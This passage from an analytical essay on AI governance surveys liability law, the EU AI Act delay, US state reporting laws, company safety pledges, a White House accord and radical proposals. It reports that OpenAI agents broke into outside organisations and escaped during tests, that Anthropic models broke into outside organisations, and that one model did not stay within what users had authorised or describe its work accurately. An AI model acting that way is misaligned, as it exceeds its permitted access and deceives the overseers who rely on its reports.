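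Existing law may not fit such cases well. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. A criminal conviction usually also requires proof of someone's state of mind, which is difficult when nobody intended the act. At a discussion in Washington in October, lawyers said that courts would look at the company's conduct rather than the model's, but that responsibility would be harder to assign when several parties had modified an open model. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that they also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that 1957 law, operators of American nuclear plants must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, and in return their total liability is limited.

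In November the Government Accountability Office reported that it had covertly tested four popular chatbots and obtained material that could help someone plan an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, began preparing hearings for the Congress that would convene in January. OpenAI replied that the office had tested an old version of ChatGPT months earlier and that newer models were safer, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Both could be right, because an auditor that takes months to test and publish will nearly always be describing a product that the company has already replaced. The company can then dismiss the findings without showing that it has fixed the problem.

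Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models. Keith (2026) reported in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that people from industry and advocacy groups met in Washington on 1 December to discuss what the next Congress should do about attacks on essential services.

### Laws that started earlier

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, exam marking and policing. A chatbot that can draft a poem or sort job applications has no single use, so lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. These rules began to apply in August 2025.

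The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, partly because the technical standards companies would need to follow were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the delay became law on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Most of the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal. Those for AI inside products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

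Some of this delay was useful. If the law had passed in its first form in 2022, it would have done very little about general-purpose models and might have become outdated as quickly as the American law on digital tapes. But the same legislators needed only eight months to postpone the law's duties, after taking 38 months to write them.

American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois has passed laws on particular uses of AI. One, signed in August 2024 and in effect since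 January 2026, prohibits discrimination by AI in hiring, and another bans AI therapy.

A 15-day or 72-hour limit would have been much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI waited after recording the Medicare breach. But California's definition of a critical incident depends heavily on deaths, injuries or a raised risk of catastrophe, so an agent reading files in a statistics portal may not qualify. Even if it did, the law would have required OpenAI to inform officials in California, but would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

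These state laws may not last either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that must comply with California's law for now may therefore hope that a weaker federal rule will replace it.

### Promises and reversals

A company can adopt or abandon voluntary restraints immediately, because it doesn't need to persuade a legislature. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic faced the same incentive as Schelling's hockey players, who went without helmets to avoid a disadvantage against opponents who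 did the same.

Yet Anthropic still paused some of its work. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It halted its outside hacking tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its written promise was therefore a poor guide to what it did, since it gave up the general commitment when competition made it hard to keep but accepted a shorter pause after the break-ins.

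OpenAI's handling of its Astra models fits this pattern. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or describe its work accurately to them. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, promoting it as its best model for complex professional work, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Withholding a finished product is a real sacrifice for a company, particularly one that was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But the delay lasted less than two months, which is much easier to accept than a delay with no end date. OpenAI also decided by itself that the newer model was safe enough.

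Governments have reversed themselves too.

| Measure | Announced or adopted | Dropped or delayed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order making developers report on their largest training runs | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |
| Australia's ten mandatory safeguards (proposal) | September 2024 | December 2025 | 15 months |
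| EU high-risk duties due in August 2026 | Mid-2024 | July 2026 | About 24 months |

This list includes only reversals, so it cannot show how common they are. California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on time, and Australia has returned to the policy it shelved. The reversals also differed in how much resistance they met. President Trump revoked the American order on his first day back in office, and Anthropic could change its own policy at any time. The EU's delay had to go through the normal legislative process, where opponents could object in public.

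### An accord and a telephone line

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days later he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

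If an outside auditor had examined OpenAI's testing in June, it might have asked why the company's monitors covered only some of the work. But an auditor's value depends largely on who chooses it, what it may see and whether it can publish its findings. A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor that reads its policies once a year, and such an auditor would probably not have noticed the agents' messages.

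Four days before the accord, the United States and China had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. An earlier attempt at dialogue led to only one formal meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

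The incident channel came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. Washington and Moscow took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a direct link. The newer agreement was faster, but governments can announce a channel long before anyone has tested it. The need for one is still clear. For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public did not know who had sent the agents. Participants in RAND's simulated crisis had struggled with the same uncertainty. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of an American company, five days would have been a long time for Beijing to guess who was responsible. A direct line would help only if Washington knew, and OpenAI itself did not know until 20 July.

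### Quick repairs or late ones

These events offer a good deal of support to people who trust institutions to muddle through. Small failures exposed a weakness, and the companies published embarrassing details and changed how they work within weeks. Outsiders checked the main account. The harm was limited, and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. That is a personal judgement, and his business depends on sharing AI models openly. But he had more reason than most to be angry with OpenAI, and he publicly accepted that it had meant no harm.

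The other reading is that nearly every correction came after the damage, and that the company responsible decided how far each correction went. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and stopped the tests in July. The second escape came about two months after the company began its repairs. OpenAI decided when training could restart and when to tell the public. No law required it to pause in August or September, and the main legal consequences so far are inquiries, a lawsuit and bills for 2027.

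The record is uneven when judged by the conditions for successful trial and error. Everyone survived, although the agents were mostly trying to do well in a test, and nobody had designed them to cause harm. Hugging Face noticed within days, but in the Medicare case neither the victim nor OpenAI noticed for weeks. Tracing went well once people looked, because OpenAI had kept detailed records of its agents' actions, but a criminal group running similar agents would be unlikely to publish its logs. The correction is harder to judge. The September escape was smaller than the July attack, and OpenAI dealt with it much sooner, but OpenAI's later tests still found weaknesses almost everywhere.

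The length of the response lag also depends on which warning it is measured from. OpenAI began stopping the tests nearly eight weeks after the first signs appeared inside the company. That lag measures how quickly a company can repair its own systems. Biden's order first required reports on large training runs in 2023, but in December 2026 the United States still had no national law that would make a developer report such an incident. This longer lag is more relevant to whether a company will have to make those repairs when a rival is ahead.

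All these lags come from incidents that somebody found and disclosed. OpenAI searched its old records because of the Hugging Face attack, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have searched, and Australia might never have heard about the portal. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. This duty would make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill, but OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare breach in June because it did not yet know about it.

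## Proposals for radical change and how they have fared

Even if small changes, such as a legal duty to report breaches, come too late, there is reason to try drastic ones only if they would do better. The main proposals for drastic change differ greatly in who would have to agree to them and in how much harm they could cause.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom offered two general remedies for a world where an invention could destroy civilisation. The first, preventive policing, would let each state reliably stop any person or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. To show what that might take, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would interpret the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculated that at $140 per person a year the system would cost less than 1% of world output, and that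 it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

A government could build such a system without asking other countries. But if one person could start a plague that killed billions, every government would have to build such a system, because attackers could work in any country that refused.

The system would also have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom thought more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. In a population of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. If the software wrongly accused one person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom expected the public to accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once attackers had ruined a few great cities.

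He also acknowledged that the system could protect despots from rebellion. He suggested that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might be misused within hours or days, though he called this "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the data. He argued that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one begun in a panic. That is possible, but the careful project would also leave the cameras in place for the next government.

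### An authority over states

Bostrom's second remedy is a global authority able to make states cooperate even when their security is at stake. It could order states to dismantle a weapon and then inspect them, or keep its own arsenal in case one cheated. The most powerful states would have to consent, and they would give up the most. Bostrom noted that a single dominant superpower could, in theory, impose a solution instead.

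*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) described a similar choice for AI that greatly outstrips human abilities. People could gradually improve existing international bodies, or favour a development path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency. The second option needs less consent, but rivals who expected this would have a strong reason to race or attack.

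A world authority could also become a catastrophe itself if a tyrant or a narrow interest group captured it, because no outside country could shelter opponents or show that another system worked better. If the authority had a 0.2% chance each year of falling permanently into such hands, the chance over 50 years would be about 9.5%, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of reducing the risk of other catastrophes by ten percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, and Bostrom did not try to judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

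The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom feared, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Their disagreement matters because the benefit of a world authority depends on how large a danger it removes, but the authority could become tyrannical even if that danger doesn't exist.

Von Neumann objected that only countries that had already settled their conflicts could create such an authority. The history of chemical weapons suggests he overstated this. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its inspectors visit chemical plants around the world. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although they were still rivals and there was no world government.

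He was right that a ban rewards cheating. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Chemical weapons are also of limited use against a well-equipped army, so governments gave up relatively little by banning them. They would find it much harder to give up an AI system they expected to decide a war.

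### Slowing or stopping AI

In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused its training. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

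Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* was different because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, he proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
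- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is "legally challenging".
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, AI agents with harmful aims could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

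The first step, which required the least agreement, made the most progress. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk backed the general idea but then said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be much weaker protection, because a model can do harm without being released. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack.

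Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China had some grounds for this suspicion, because Amodei wanted tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment it can buy, so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions make the second step easier for Washington to accept, but they give Beijing a reason to refuse the third.

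Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained commercial race could end very badly, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whatever Amodei's motives, a speed limit that applied equally to every company would tend to keep the leader in front. Amodei's November essay proposed five elements as a minimum for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was still racing to build superintelligence and that even its best safety practices were badly inadequate.

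Stronger proposals begin with a treaty. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing power used to train AI, track advanced chips and check how their owners used them. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. The researchers believed this would work if governments adopted it immediately, but conceded that the political will did not exist.

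The ban on research is included because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds every year, a limit set at one hundredth of today's requirement would stop working after a little over four years. To make the limit last, inspectors would have to watch scientists as well as data centres, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

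The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, defended a moratorium by listing the alternatives. AI progress might hit a severe technical obstacle, or it might turn out to be surprisingly easy to give AI suitable aims. If neither happens, people have to stop the race themselves. He therefore asked opponents of a moratorium how likely they thought the first two outcomes were. The request is fair, but Amodei would add another possibility, that the problem is hard but careful companies can solve it while continuing to build AI. He rejects the idea that the odds of a good outcome are fixed, because they depend on how people build AI.

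A halt would also delay benefits. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay is a serious argument against a halt lasting decades, but a weaker one against a year's pause in training the most advanced models, because doctors and scientists could still use existing ones.

### Increasing the supply of safety

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, looked for a way to continue scientific progress without accepting the danger. He wanted societies to increase their "supply of safety" as fast as their technological power, an approach he called coceleration. He had first favoured radically slowing dangerous technologies, but he came to see serious dangers in that too, including stagnation.

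Nielsen argued that markets provide safety well when customers can see a danger and suffer from it directly. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times in its first year, and its sales never recovered. Other manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer aircraft. Early refrigerators leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and because customers couldn't see that damage, solving the problem required a treaty.

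Nielsen expects AI companies to provide safety that helps them hire people or sell products. He thinks they will tend to neglect or suppress safety work that slows their growth, however good their leaders' intentions are. Amodei gives an example of market pressure working well. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the same practices.

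One remedy Nielsen suggests is a tax on dangerous AI, which a single legislature could introduce. The rate would be hard to set. Under President Obama, the American government estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $50 of damage. The estimate fell below $10 under Trump and rose above $200 under Biden, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide is easy to measure. An AI system's danger is far harder to price. If a system has one chance in a million of killing eight billion people, and the government values each life at $1 million, the expected damage is $8 billion. At one chance in 10,000 it is $800 billion, and no test can distinguish between those two probabilities. Nielsen therefore suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security weaknesses.

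His other main idea is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would prevent catastrophes without giving the watchers too much power. His early example is DNA synthesis. Companies that make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA voluntarily check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens, though customers can easily evade the checks. Researchers have proposed checking orders in encrypted form, so the screening service never learns what a customer is making. The proposal also includes encrypted records that an outside authority could unlock if a new pathogen appeared, much as a judge issues a search warrant. A prototype called SecureDNA already uses some of these ideas.

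DNA synthesis is a favourable case for monitoring because a few companies make a physical product that software can compare with a list of dangerous sequences. Elsewhere, inspectors may not recognise an unfamiliar danger. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project, who would see an enormous effort to process uranium and have no idea what it was for. The people doing the monitoring can also be the threat. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a US army biodefence researcher.

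Nielsen does not claim to have a full solution, and he calls this kind of surveillance an idea of last resort. The name describes what he hopes to achieve, and nobody has yet built a system that achieves it. He also accepts that the only defence against some dangers may be to suppress the research that leads to them. Somebody would then have to enforce the suppression worldwide, which brings back von Neumann's objection.

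### Change in weeks, months and years

Governments have sometimes made very large changes much faster than their ordinary record would suggest.

| Change | Time taken | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|
| End of civilian car production in the United States, 1942 | 9 weeks after Pearl Harbor | 18 months of rearmament |
| International Monetary Fund and World Bank | 3-week conference in 1944, in force 17 months later | British and American drafts since 1941–42 |
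| United Nations | 2-month conference in 1945, in force 4 months later | Great-power talks in 1944 |
| First widely tested COVID-19 vaccine | 327 days from published gene sequence to British authorisation | Decades of research |

American military spending rose from less than 2% of national output in 1940 to about 37% in 1944. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Von Neumann recalled that the army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, where he began his military work, expanded fiftyfold.

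This shows how quickly a government can redirect an economy when most people agree on the goal. It was not radical social change in the sense used here, because Congress continued to sit, elections took place on time and most economic controls ended soon after the war. Speed also made grave injustices easier. In 1942 the government began imprisoning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. It did not formally apologise until 1988.

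The international bodies founded between 1944 and 1949 came closer to radical change, because states accepted new and lasting obligations. But the great powers protected themselves with a veto, which each permanent member of the Security Council can use to block action against itself. The veto is a large part of why the United Nations could not control nuclear weapons. Governments also negotiated an International Trade Organization, but the American Congress never approved it, so they had to rely on a more limited trade agreement from 1947 for almost half a century.

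The response to COVID-19 in 2020 included several failures and one great success, the rapid development of vaccines. Scientists published the virus's gene sequence on 10 January, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March. On 2 December, Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Governments helped by ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build factories during the trials.

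Scientists and companies designed and made a Covid-19 vaccine in less than a year, but by the time Britain authorised it, the official global death toll was about 1.5 million. In the United States, faulty test kits from the country's own disease control agency had delayed testing for much of February 2020. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received one. Governments adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to a later annex.

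### Whether change has to wait for disaster

All the changes in the table came during or after a disaster. But these examples are famous because they succeeded, so they make disasters seem more likely to lead to reform than they are. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without producing anything like the institutions of 1945. The First World War led to the League of Nations, but the League failed to prevent the Second World War.

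People have also acted before a disaster, usually on a smaller scale. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists seem to have complied until a conference in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules seven months later. The moratorium had two advantages that an AI pause would lack. The scientists were a small community that depended largely on public money, and no company stood to lose a lot of money by waiting.

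If large reforms usually need a disaster first, it matters a great deal whether a survivable disaster or an irreversible one comes first. Suppose that in any year a serious but survivable disaster is nine times as likely as an irreversible one, and that half of the survivable disasters lead to reforms that end the danger. The reforms then come first about 82% of the time. If the two kinds of disaster are equally likely, the reforms come first only a third of the time. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the reforms take effect immediately and work perfectly.

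AI has already produced survivable warnings, which led to some repairs. A warning does more good if people have already prepared a response. The wartime and post-war governments had drafts and half-built factories ready, and the vaccine developers had earlier research on related viruses. Advocates of a treaty can therefore prepare by testing ways to monitor chips and agreeing on who would inspect whom, even while no government will sign it. This preparation won't help if the first disaster leaves nobody able to carry out the plan.

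### Adding up small reforms

A middle view between these drastic proposals and muddling through is that many small reforms can add up to radical change. Bostrom himself recommended starting with partial measures, such as tracking biological equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers. He and his colleagues also suggested that governments solve easier international problems first, to gain practice for harder ones. Amodei's three steps are similarly gradual, beginning with something one company can do alone and ending with an agreement between rival powers.

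European integration is a closer precedent for a 25-to-50-year period than Britain's century of reform. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and three smaller countries agreed to put two industries, coal and steel, under a common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. By 1999, 48 years later, eleven countries shared a currency, and their courts applied European law even when it conflicted with national law. Few voters in 1951 would have approved all of this at once.

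The European example also shows that this approach may depend heavily on favorable conditions. Integration began six years after a devastating war, under American military protection, among countries that wanted to trade with one another. Governments could take decades over it because delay did not threaten anyone's survival. Members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020. This right protects people from a bad authority, but it would weaken one that had to control a dangerous technology everywhere.

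Whether small reforms are enough depends heavily on how often they come. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 1% and each reform reduces it by a tenth. With no reforms, the total risk over 50 years is 39%. With one reform every five years it is about 28%, and with one every year about 9.5%. These figures assume nobody reverses a reform and new technology does not push the risk back up.
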